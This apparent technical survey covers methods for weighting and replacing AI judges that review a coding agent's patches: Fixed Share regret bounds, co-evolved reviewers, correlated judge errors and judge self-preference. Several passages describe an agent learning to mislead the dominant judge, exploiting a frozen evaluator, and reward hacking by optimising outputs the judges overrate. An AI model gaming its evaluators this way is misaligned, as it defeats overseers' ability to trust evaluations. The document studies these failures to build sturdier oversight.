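Nobody can store $10^{18}$ weights, but nobody needs to. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced a rule called Fixed Share that keeps one weight per evaluator. After each round it first updates the weights as exponential weights does, which gives evaluator $i$ the probability $v_{t,i}$. Then every evaluator gives away a small share $\alpha$ of its weight, split equally among the others:

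$$p_{t+1,i} = (1-\alpha)\,v_{t,i} + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i} v_{t,j}$$

This update is equivalent to running exponential weights over all schedules, with unequal initial weights. Each schedule's initial weight is the probability of drawing it at random when the first judge is equally likely to be any of the eight, and before each later round the schedule keeps its judge with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise switches to one of the other seven. The selector needs only the total weight of the schedules that use judge $i$ in the next round, since that is the probability with which it should follow judge $i$. Some of those schedules also use judge $i$ in the current round and the rest switch from other judges, which gives the two terms of the update. A schedule's future judges depend only on its current judge, so the selector can keep one combined weight for all schedules that now use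 the same judge.

The regret bound follows from the earlier result for unequal initial weights, in which $\ln N$ becomes the logarithm of one over the evaluator's initial weight. A schedule with $S$ changes has an initial weight of $\frac1N\left(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\right)^S(1-\alpha)^{T-1-S}$, so

$$R_T^{(S)} \;\le\; \frac1\eta\left[\ln N + S\ln\frac{N-1}{\alpha} + (T-1-S)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

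The best share is $\alpha = S/(T-1)$, the frequency of changes. For five changes, $\alpha$ is 0.0049, the term in square brackets is 43.4, the best learning rate is 0.58, and the bound is 149 errors. This is only 3 errors higher than the bound from counting schedules, and Fixed Share uses eight weights instead of $10^{18}$.

In the two-phase example, these settings reduce the expected number of errors from 523 to about 26. Sharing keeps judge 2's weight at about 0.16% throughout the first phase, however many errors it makes. After the change, the high learning rate multiplies judge 2's odds against judge 1 by 1.8 on every patch, so judge 2 has more than half of the weight by the twelfth patch.

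The same settings make the selector more sensitive to noise. If one judge is best throughout, the bound is 87 instead of 32.6, mainly because the learning rate is more than four times as high.

*Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) uses a slightly different update, in which each evaluator also gets back a share of the weight it gives away: $p_{t+1,i} = \alpha/N + (1-\alpha)v_{t,i}$. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) notes that the two updates are equivalent once $\alpha$ is rescaled. The tuned bound printed in the 2012 paper gives 159 for the example instead of 149, because it counts the first choice of evaluator as a sixth change. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) identifies a smaller difference of the same kind, which is that Herbster and Warmuth don't allow a change from an evaluator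 to itself, so each change contributes $\ln(N-1)$ to their bound instead of $\ln N$.

A related method raises any weight below a minimum to that minimum after each update, instead of sharing weight. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes this as a projection onto the set of weightings in which every weight is at least the minimum. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that it has essentially the same regret bound as sharing.

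For a selector that reports an averaged probability and whose loss is the squared distance, the noise term $\eta T/8$ again disappears. At $\eta = 1/2$, the shifting regret is at most $2\times 43.4$, or about 87, for five changes, compared with 4.2 for no changes. This bound has the form of Herbster and Warmuth's original result, in which the additional loss is of order $S\ln N + S\ln(T/S)$. It grows slowly with the length of the run, reaching 110 after 10,000 patches.

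### When neither S nor T is known

Fixed Share has two settings, and both depend on the number of changes as well as on the number of rounds. A team that doesn't know $T$ could let them fall over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound for decreasing $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$. If the share before round $t$ is $1/t$ and the learning rate is $c/\sqrt t$, their theorem simplifies to

$$R_T^{(S)} \;\le\; \sqrt T\left[\frac{\ln N + S\ln(NT) + 2}{c} + \frac c4\right]$$

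for every $T$ and every $S$ at once. With $c = 7.2$, which is about right for a single change, the bound after 1,023 patches is 116 for one change and 276 for five. For 20 changes it is 876, more than three times the 265 in the table. The constant $c$ can't suit all values of $S$, so the bound grows in proportion to $S$ instead of its square root. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) criticizes Fixed Share on this ground, and gives the best bound that its analysis yields without prior information as $S\sqrt{T\ln(NT)}$, up to a constant.

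Guessing $S$ roughly adds little to the bound, though. The team can run ten copies of Fixed Share, tuned for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 changes, and choose among them with ordinary exponential weights. If the true number of changes is five, the copy tuned for four has a bound of 150. Choosing among ten copies adds at most $\sqrt{1023\ln 10/2}$, or 34, which brings the total to 184. This method needs 80 weights and either a known $T$ or the doubling trick. For logarithmic loss, Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives a way to tune $\alpha$ automatically. The additional loss is no more than that of estimating the bias of a coin, but the memory grows in proportion to $NT$.

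Other methods have no settings. AdaNormalHedge, the method in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, extends the NormalHedge rule described earlier. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) instead bounds the regret on every interval of consecutive rounds, with a bound of order $(\sqrt{\ln N} + \log T)\sqrt\tau$ for an interval of $\tau$ rounds. A schedule with $S$ changes divides the run into $S+1$ intervals, and the square roots of their lengths add up to at most $\sqrt{(S+1)T}$. The shifting regret is therefore of order $(\sqrt{\ln N}+\log T)\sqrt{(S+1)T}$, which is the best possible up to the factor $\log T$. This requires no advance knowledge of the changes or their number.

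Sometimes the same few judges keep returning to the top, for example if the agent alternates between a Python repository and a C++ one. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* gives a method that exploits this by giving more of the shared weight to judges that did well in the past. Counting schedules shows how large the gain can be. If only two of the eight judges are ever best, the bound for five changes falls from 146 to about 132. For two of 800 judges, it falls from 189 to 149. The gain is small for a short list because most of the bound comes from finding the change points, which memory doesn't help with.

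These bounds still hold for an adaptive system under the conditions given earlier, but such a system can increase $S$. If an agent needs about 20 patches to learn to mislead whichever judge has the most weight, it causes about 50 changes in 1,023 rounds. The bound is then 389, which is a useful guarantee only if the best sequence is excellent. Like ordinary regret, shifting regret doesn't account for how the agent would have reacted to other judges.

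### Replacing the evaluators themselves

Fixed Share can only switch among the eight judges it started with. If the agent improves until none of them can distinguish its good patches from its bad ones, even the best sequence of those judges performs poorly. The team then needs new judges and a way to decide when to switch to one of them.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, using a program that searches for better agents. The program keeps an archive of versions. Each version is a workspace containing the code and prompts of one or more task agents, such as a coder, and of evaluators, such as a code reviewer. Another agent in the workspace produces new versions by editing all of this, including its own instructions. The program tests versions on sample tasks, and a version whose descendants score well gets more tests and more descendants.

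An experiment with a fixed evaluator shows why the evaluators have to change. One agent wrote machine-learning papers, and a fixed reviewer decided which to accept. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish one version of the writer from another and the search had nothing left to improve. *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on an earlier version of the work, compares the agent to a student who studies only for one exam and stops once it is easy.

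Changing the evaluator continually would be no better, since a score of 80% from one evaluator can't be compared with a score of 70% from another. The program therefore divides the search into epochs. It freezes the evaluator within each epoch, so that each version has a fixed probability of success on each task and the epoch is an ordinary search with a fixed objective. The program can switch to a new evaluator only at the checkpoints between epochs.

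At a checkpoint, the search compares the current evaluator with challengers from the archive on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. It hides the anchor results from the agent that writes the edits. The score of an evaluator with $s$ correct and $f$ wrong answers is the 5th percentile of a Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution, a cautious estimate of its accuracy. For example, 80 correct answers out of 100 give a score of about 0.73, while 9 out of 10 give only 0.64. The search then switches to the evaluator with the highest score, or keeps the current one if there is a tie.

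After a replacement, the program erases every record that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates the ranking of the versions. It keeps results that don't depend on the evaluator, such as test results. The doubling trick also discards records, but those are still valid, whereas the verdicts erased here measure something the search no longer optimizes for. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking stayed nearly the same after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator had little influence. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1.

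Erasure is expensive, because the search may have to test old versions again. The checkpoints are therefore spaced geometrically, each about $\rho$ times as late as the one before. A replacement after $c$ evaluations affects at most $c$ records. If the first checkpoint is at $h$ and the last at $h\rho^Q \le B$, where $B$ is the total number of evaluations, the total is at most

$$\sum_{q=0}^{Q} h\rho^q \;=\; \frac{h(\rho^{Q+1}-1)}{\rho-1} \;<\; \frac{\rho B}{\rho-1}$$

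With $\rho = 2$ this is $2B$. Several of the experiments use a budget of 12,288 evaluations, so at most 24,576 records need reprocessing. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations instead, the number could reach 750,300.

The long gaps between checkpoints can also leave a poor judge in place. In a run of 1,023 patches with $\rho = 2$, the last checkpoint falls after patch 512, so a judge that becomes poor just afterwards stays for the rest of the run. In the two-phase example, Fixed Share moved most of its weight within 12 patches. Because each epoch is longer than the one before, a system that learns to satisfy its frozen evaluator also has more and more time to exploit it.

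### Stricter code reviewers

The most informative experiment for a team with a coding agent used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. A reviewer who couldn't see the tests read each task and the coder's patch, then decided whether to accept the patch. The anchor was a set of 114 patches by three other models. Half of the patches had passed the tests, and the other half were near misses. Patches of this kind passed 91% of the individual tests on average.

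The search replaced the reviewer 11 times, using eight different reviewers in all. The anchor score of the reviewer in use rose from 0.03 to 0.48. These scores are lower estimates, so they can rise with more examples even when accuracy doesn't. A reviewer that is right exactly half the time scores about 0.27 after 10 examples and 0.42 after 100. Iacob and colleagues attribute the gain from the first replacement to more evidence, since the new reviewer worked the same way as the old one. Later reviewers used different methods. One wrote a checklist from the task before looking at the patch, and the last applied the patch to a copy of the repository.

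Every search patch also had a test result, so we can check whether reviewers with higher anchor scores were also better at judging the coder's own work. The table lists the seven reviewers that followed the original one.

| Reviewer | Anchor score | Patches judged | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 230 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 39 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
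| 3 | 0.22 | 150 | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 262 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 232 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 201 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 7 (last) | 0.48 | 1,181 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

The first six reviewers accepted nearly everything. Reviewer 6 had a clearly higher anchor score than reviewer 5, yet it accepted passing and failing patches at the same rate. Only the last reviewer was much stricter with failing patches. On the 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, while its predecessors accepted 85%. The 95% interval for that drop is 12 to 80 percentage points. It also accepted only 47% of the passing patches, while its predecessors accepted 89%. The average of its accuracy on passing and on failing patches was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for its predecessors.

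Whether this is an improvement depends on how the team counts errors. At the error rates for the 337 shared patches, the last reviewer makes fewer errors in total only if more than 39% of the patches fail. During the search, it judged 1,181 patches, of which 25% failed. It was wrong about roughly 636 (54%), whereas a reviewer that accepted every patch would have been wrong about 298. Exponential weights with a loss of 1 for every error would have moved weight away from the reviewer that the anchor ranked first.

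That would have been a bad result for the search, which is meant to find the better coder, because a reviewer that accepts every patch can't tell coders apart. The problem comes from how the loss is defined. If a wrongly accepted patch has a loss of 1 and a wrongly rejected one a loss of 1/3, passing and failing patches count about equally here. The last reviewer's total loss is then about 253, compared with 298 for accepting everything. Before the first round, a team that merges patches should set the two losses according to how much harm each kind of error does to it.

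It is less clear that the reviewers improved the coder. At low reasoning effort, the best coder from this search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best coder from a search without an evolving reviewer solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. This search had also used more tokens by the time it produced its best coder, 587 million against 429 million. It produced that coder after the third replacement, when the anchor score was still 0.22, so the strict reviewer can't have guided the edits that led to it.

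The evidence from mathematical proofs is somewhat more direct. Graders from the full method agreed with human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs, while graders from a search without replacements agreed on 56.0%. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 57.6% to 76.9% for the full method and from 44.7% to 67.2% for the search without replacements.

### Accuracy on the anchor and losses on live patches

The theory behind the replacements concerns one comparison at a time. Let $Q(e)$ be the true accuracy of evaluator $e$ on the anchor and $b(e)$ its estimated score, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than $\xi$. (Iacob and colleagues write $\eta$ for this tolerance, which here is the learning rate.) The evaluator $e'$ with the highest estimate then satisfies

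$$Q(e') \;\ge\; b(e') - \xi \;\ge\; b(e^*) - \xi \;\ge\; Q(e^*) - 2\xi,$$

where $e^*$ is the candidate that is truly best. The accuracy on the anchor therefore falls by at most $2\xi$ at a replacement. If the estimates are exact, every replacement raises the accuracy by at least one example, so there can be at most 114 replacements on 114 patches.

The guarantee is loose when it relies on estimates from 114 results. The paper's general inequality allows the 5th percentile to lie up to 0.21 below the mean of the distribution, and doubling that gives 0.41. A normal approximation gives 0.08 and 0.15, not counting any error in the mean itself. Small losses could also add up over 11 replacements. Comparing many candidates on the same examples also makes it more likely that the winner's score was lucky.

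Even a perfect comparison would cover only the anchor, which contains none of the coder's patches. Reviewer 6 shows that a higher score on the anchor can mean little for those patches. Iacob and colleagues name the anchor as the main limit of their method, because a biased anchor lets the evaluators drift and even a good one confines them to what it can measure. They can extend the test with outputs that the previous evaluator accepted, and they do this to counter reviewers' preference for machine-written papers (discussed in the next section). But the guarantee then applies to a different objective in each epoch.

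Exponential weights and Fixed Share bound the total loss on the system's own outputs, including every error made while the weights were still shifting. The anchor's guarantee doesn't limit how many such errors a reviewer can make before the next checkpoint. But the online methods need reference verdicts on live patches throughout the run. With a random sample of about 200 references, Fixed Share's bound for five changes rises from 149 to about 303. A team that relies on the anchor can use the same 114 labels at every checkpoint. The online methods also can't create a better evaluator when the whole pool is poor.

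A team can use both by testing new judges on the anchor, admitting the promising ones to the pool at a checkpoint, and using Fixed Share to set each judge's weight from live references. If it admits judges only at checkpoints and restarts Fixed Share at each one, the bound for the whole run is the sum of the epochs' bounds. A judge that does well on the anchor but badly on the agent's current patches, as reviewer 6 did, would then lose its weight within the epoch instead of keeping its place until the end.

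## When even the best evaluator is wrong

Dividing the regret bound by the number of rounds gives a bound on the selector's average loss:

$$\frac{\hat L_T}{T} \;\le\; \frac{L^*_T}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate, but the first doesn't. If the best of the eight judges errs on 30% of the patches, the guarantee for 1,023 rounds is an error rate of at most 33.2%. That limit falls to 31.0% for 10,000 rounds and 30.1% for a million, but never below the best judge's 30%.

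The selector can do better than the floor when different judges lead at different times, because regret can be negative. But if each judge's chance of error stays the same from patch to patch, regardless of what happened before, any rule that follows one judge per patch errs at least 30% of the time in expectation. A better learning rate or a longer run won't change that. The team needs better judges, perhaps co-evolved ones like those in the previous section, or a way of combining verdicts that corrects individual errors.

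### Errors that judges share

A patch that fools all eight judges changes neither the weights nor the regret. The team can still notice such patches if the reference verdicts are correct, because the average loss goes up.

If the reference makes the same mistake as the judges, the mistake doesn't show up in the average loss either. Suppose 60 bad patches pass the tests and all eight judges accept them. Every loss on those patches is 0, so a judge with 307 measured errors has actually made 367, and its true error rate is 36% instead of 30%. Rechecking disagreements won't find these patches, because the judges agree on them. An engineer might find some of them by reviewing a random sample of the patches that all eight judges accepted.

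How much combining judges can help depends on how often they err on the same patches. Suppose three judges each err on 30% of patches, independently from one patch to the next. A rule that follows one of them on each patch makes about 307 errors on average in 1,023 rounds, however the three judges' errors are related. The number of errors a majority vote makes depends heavily on how they are related.

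| How the errors fall | Following one judge | Majority vote | Majority's errors in 1,023 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two judges on the same patch | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Independently | 30% | 21.6% | 221 |
| Always all three together | 30% | 30% | 307 |
| Always exactly two together | 30% | 45% | 460 |

The majority is wrong when at least two judges are. If the judges err independently, this happens with probability $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$. In the last row, each of the three pairs errs together on 15% of patches, so each judge is wrong on 30% of patches and the majority is wrong on 45%.

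Voting can also do worse than the best judge when the judges differ in quality. If three independent judges err on 10%, 35% and 35% of patches, the majority errs on 16.8%, while exponential weights soon favors the first judge and its error rate approaches 10%.

### Competing with the best combination

Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, criticize methods that compete only with the best single expert because they overlook committees that outperform all of their members. The classical argument for committees is Condorcet's jury theorem. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority approaches 100% as their number grows. If eight independent judges each have a 30% error rate, their majority has an error rate of 12.6% when a coin flip breaks ties.

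A selector can compete with committees by treating each one as an evaluator, like the panels mentioned earlier. Eight judges form 255 committees, including those with one member. The team already has all eight verdicts and the reference, so it can calculate every committee's loss without further queries. Exponential weights over the 255 committees has a regret of at most $\sqrt{1023 \times \ln 255/2}$, or 53.2, against the best of them. This bound is 20.6 more than the bound against the best judge, and it holds whether or not the judges' errors are independent. With eight independent judges, the selector's expected number of errors is at most 129 + 53 = 182, compared with 307 for following one judge at a time.

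The same method covers every rule for turning verdicts into decisions. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns "merge" or "return" to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The regret bound against the best of them is 53.3. In the last row of the table, the judge that disagrees with the other two is always right. A rule that sides with that judge whenever the verdicts split never errs, so the selector would make at most about 53 errors, compared with 460 for the majority.

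For eight judges there are 256 patterns and $2^{256}$ rules. Because the weights separate by pattern, the selector doesn't have to list the rules and only has to count, for each pattern, how often merging would have been wrong and how often returning would have been wrong. The regret bound is 301, which is too high to be useful for 1,023 patches. It would be 84 if only 20 patterns occurred and the team had set the learning rate for that number.

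There is also a limit to how few mistakes these rules can make, because they give the same decision to any two patches with the same eight verdicts. If all eight judges accept 600 patches and 90 of those are bad, every rule either merges the 90 bad ones or returns the 510 good ones.

The algorithm needs a small change when it averages probabilities. Wang claims a regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ against the best fixed weighting of the judges and cites the standard analysis of exponential weights. That analysis covers losses that are linear in the weights, for which the best weighting always puts everything on one judge. Squared distance isn't linear in the weights, and a mixture can beat every individual judge. The algorithm can instead update the weights using the slope of its own loss rather than the judges' losses. If judge $i$ reports $x_i$, the weighted average is $p$ and the reference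 is $y$, it assigns judge $i$ a loss of $2(p-y)x_i$. Because squared distance is convex, the regret against any fixed weighting is at most the regret computed from these assigned losses. They span an interval of at most 2 in each round, so the bound is twice the usual one, or 65.2.

Liu and Etesami assume that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and that each expert has a fixed accuracy. One of their algorithms starts with all the experts voting and estimates their accuracies. Once the estimates are precise enough to tell which of two experts is more accurate, it tests whether the weaker one and those below it still improve the vote, and removes them if not. In a test with five language models answering common-sense questions, it settled on a committee of three with an accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 66.4% for a general-purpose bandit method.

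The regret of this algorithm is of order $N\ln T/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two experts. For eight judges at least two percentage points apart, that is over 138,000, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than the 1,023 rounds. A second algorithm, for weighted votes, has a regret of order $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$, or about 238. Liu and Etesami state that their guarantees hold for correlated experts because the algorithms use only each expert's own accuracy. But individual accuracies can't identify the best committee unless the errors are independent. The trios in the table above all have the same individual accuracies, yet the accuracy of their majority votes differs widely.

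### Judges that favour their own work

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to rate its own outputs too highly. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could recognize their own news summaries and favoured them. For the software team, this matters if a judge and the coding agent run on the same model. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate for bad patches is ten percentage points higher when they come from this agent than when they come from another. If 40% of the patches are bad, that adds about 41 errors in 1,023 rounds.

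Later work disputes how much of the measured self-preference is real. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that self-preference does damage only when the judge's own answer is the worse one. This tends to happen on questions that are hard for the judge, so it may be voting almost at random. To separate self-preference from random voting, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for it.

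They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The effect reversed for GPT-4 on news summaries, the setting of the 2024 finding. GPT-4 voted for its own weaker summaries with probability 49.2%, but the probability was about 18 points higher for other models' weaker summaries.

Models differed widely around the average, from reversals like this one to cases where much of the bias remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points of that remained after the control. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias. Asking the judges to reason before voting helped some and made others worse.

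*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests another explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable. On a coding benchmark, self-preference persisted even among the outputs judges found most predictable. It was also stronger for outputs a judge identified as its own.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Eight models from four families answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. To control for answer quality, the study compared the rank each answer received from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight judges did this, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for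 Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Obvious remedies had little effect. Without the scoring criteria, the average bias was 1.26 positions. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

How often a judge puts its own answer first is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the whole panel also ranked them best by a wide margin. Every judge ranked the Qwen models' answers low, though the Qwen judges ranked them higher than the other judges did.

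The comparison with other judges is also limited because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so we can't tell from the results whether the judge or the panel was closer to the clinical truth. Nor would we notice a preference that all the judges shared. Length may be one such preference, since an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. Ansari and colleagues also cite a finding by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that language-model judges may prefer machine-written clinical answers to human ones, mainly because of their length and wording. In one experiment from that work, long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

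Exponential weights treats self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own model's outputs, like any other error. If the references are correct and the pool includes good judges without the bias, the weight moves to them and the usual regret bound applies. If every judge has the bias, even the best judge's loss is higher. A reference from the agent's own model family can reward the biased judges and shift weight toward them.

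### Nine judges and about two votes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a team averages the scores of $J$ judges and the assessed system searches for outputs with a high average. They write each judge's score as the true quality of the output, plus an offset that is constant for the task, plus an error that depends on the output. If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, then

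$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

Disagreement here means the variance of the scores around their average for one output, assuming the judges have the same offset. The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$. Averaging cancels the part of the error that makes judges disagree and leaves the part they share.

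Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading language models from seven families amounted to about two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would do only as well as $1/0.44$, or about 2.3, independent ones.

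Now suppose the coding agent writes $K$ candidate patches and submits the one with the highest average score. This favors good patches, but also patches that the judges overrate. If the average error has mean zero, variance $v$, and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance, the submitted patch's expected overrating is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from the offset. The next table gives the figures for eight judges with $\sigma = 1$ and 32 candidates.

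| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance of the average error | Disagreement | Equivalent independent judges | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 8.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 2.51 |

With a single judge, the bound on overrating is 2.63. Eight judges with a correlation of 0.44 lower it to 1.88, but it returns to 2.63 if the agent writes about 900 candidates instead of 32. The last row has the highest bound, although the team might find it the most reassuring because the judges hardly ever disagree.

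The team can't detect shared errors from scores alone. Suppose we raise the assumed true quality of a patch by some amount and lower every judge's error by the same amount. The scores don't change, so no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart. The team needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. They also show that random noise in a single anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two anchors with independent errors solve this in simulation, but real anchors are harder to find. Afrin and Shihab considered using two reward models from different families, but these had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

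The bound on overrating still holds if the agent adjusts each candidate to the scores of earlier ones, as long as the judges' average error on the next candidate, given everything that has happened so far, still has mean zero and the same limit on its tails. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this condition, because training on the judges' scores moves the agent towards outputs that the judges overrate. If each round of training raised the average error by 0.1, it would reach 2 after twenty rounds, more than the 1.88 that the bound allows for the whole search. The regret bound of exponential weights does not need this condition, but training on the judges' scores can raise the best judge's error rate, and therefore the floor.

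Their experiments support averaging, though on a small scale. They used five reward models to score 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small model, and only 3% were correct. The plain average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the best single judge, chosen on separate data, did so for 7.5%. None of the other rules they tried was reliably better than the plain average. They also derived a certificate that uses labelled data to bound the overrating. With 80 labelled pairs, it was valid but too loose to be useful in all 855 cases, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

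### Weighting judges without reference verdicts

Statistical models can estimate how reliable each judge is from the scores alone. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, borrows a model from educational testing, where it describes how students of different ability answer exam questions. Each output $i$ has an unknown quality $\theta_i$. The probability that judge $j$ gives it a score of at least $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{j,k})}}$$

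The thresholds $\beta_{j,k}$ describe how strict the judge is, and $\alpha_j$ describes how sharply its scores respond to quality. A judge that scores at random gets an $\alpha_j$ near zero, so it has almost no influence. The method alternates between estimating the qualities and estimating the judges' parameters until both converge. It uses human labels only afterwards, to check the result.

An older approach, Dawid–Skene, estimates a full error matrix for each judge. For five judges on a five-point scale, it estimates 125 numbers. AGORA estimates only 25, so it works better with small samples. Ahn tested both methods on human-rated summaries, dialogue and translations. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings for a pool of five judges, the best of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

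| Benchmark | Best single judge | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Dialogue | 0.700 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Translations | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |

The plain average did worse than the best judge on all three benchmarks because it weighted the four weaker judges as heavily as the strong one. AGORA did slightly better than the best judge, without any information about which judge was best. With random samples of only 50 summaries, its correlation was 0.550, compared with 0.529 for Dawid–Skene. When Ahn added up to eight judges that scored at random, the plain average's correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

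But AGORA assumes that judges' errors are independent given the output's quality. Suppose four of the five judges are near-copies that err together on 30% of patches, and the fifth errs independently on 10%. The copies always agree, and the fifth agrees with them only 66% of the time. The fifth looks unreliable from the verdicts alone, so the model would very probably follow the copies and make about 307 errors in 1,023 rounds. Exponential weights with reference verdicts makes at most about 131 errors in expectation.

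### Regret or a model of the errors

Selecting by regret is attractive because the guarantee holds for any pattern of errors and the selector needs only one running total per judge. But it can't work without reference verdicts. It also doesn't show how far to trust a particular verdict, since a judge's weight reflects its past record and not the difficulty of the patch being judged.

A statistical model can estimate the uncertainty about each patch, so the team can send doubtful ones to an engineer. It can also account for correlations if someone specifies their form. CARE, which models influences shared by several judges, beat the plain average on all three of Ahn's benchmarks but not in Afrin and Shihab's experiment.

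A wrong assumption in these models also makes their stated uncertainty wrong. Suppose nine judges, each with a 30% error rate, all accept a patch, and good and bad patches are equally common. A model that treats the judges as independent puts the odds that the patch is good at $(0.7/0.3)^9$, or about 2,000 to 1. If the nine votes are equivalent to only about two independent ones, the odds are closer to 5 to 1.

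A team with reference verdicts can combine the two approaches by adding the model's verdict to the pool as a ninth evaluator, as long as it records that verdict before the reference arrives. The team may refit the model after every patch. Adding the ninth evaluator raises the regret bound from 32.6 to 33.5. The selector then does nearly as well as the model if the model's assumptions hold, and nearly as well as the best judge even if they fail.

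Patches that all eight judges misjudge in the same way remain a problem, because the ninth verdict is based on the other eight. To catch these patches, the team needs a judge with different evidence, such as one that runs the code instead of only reading it.
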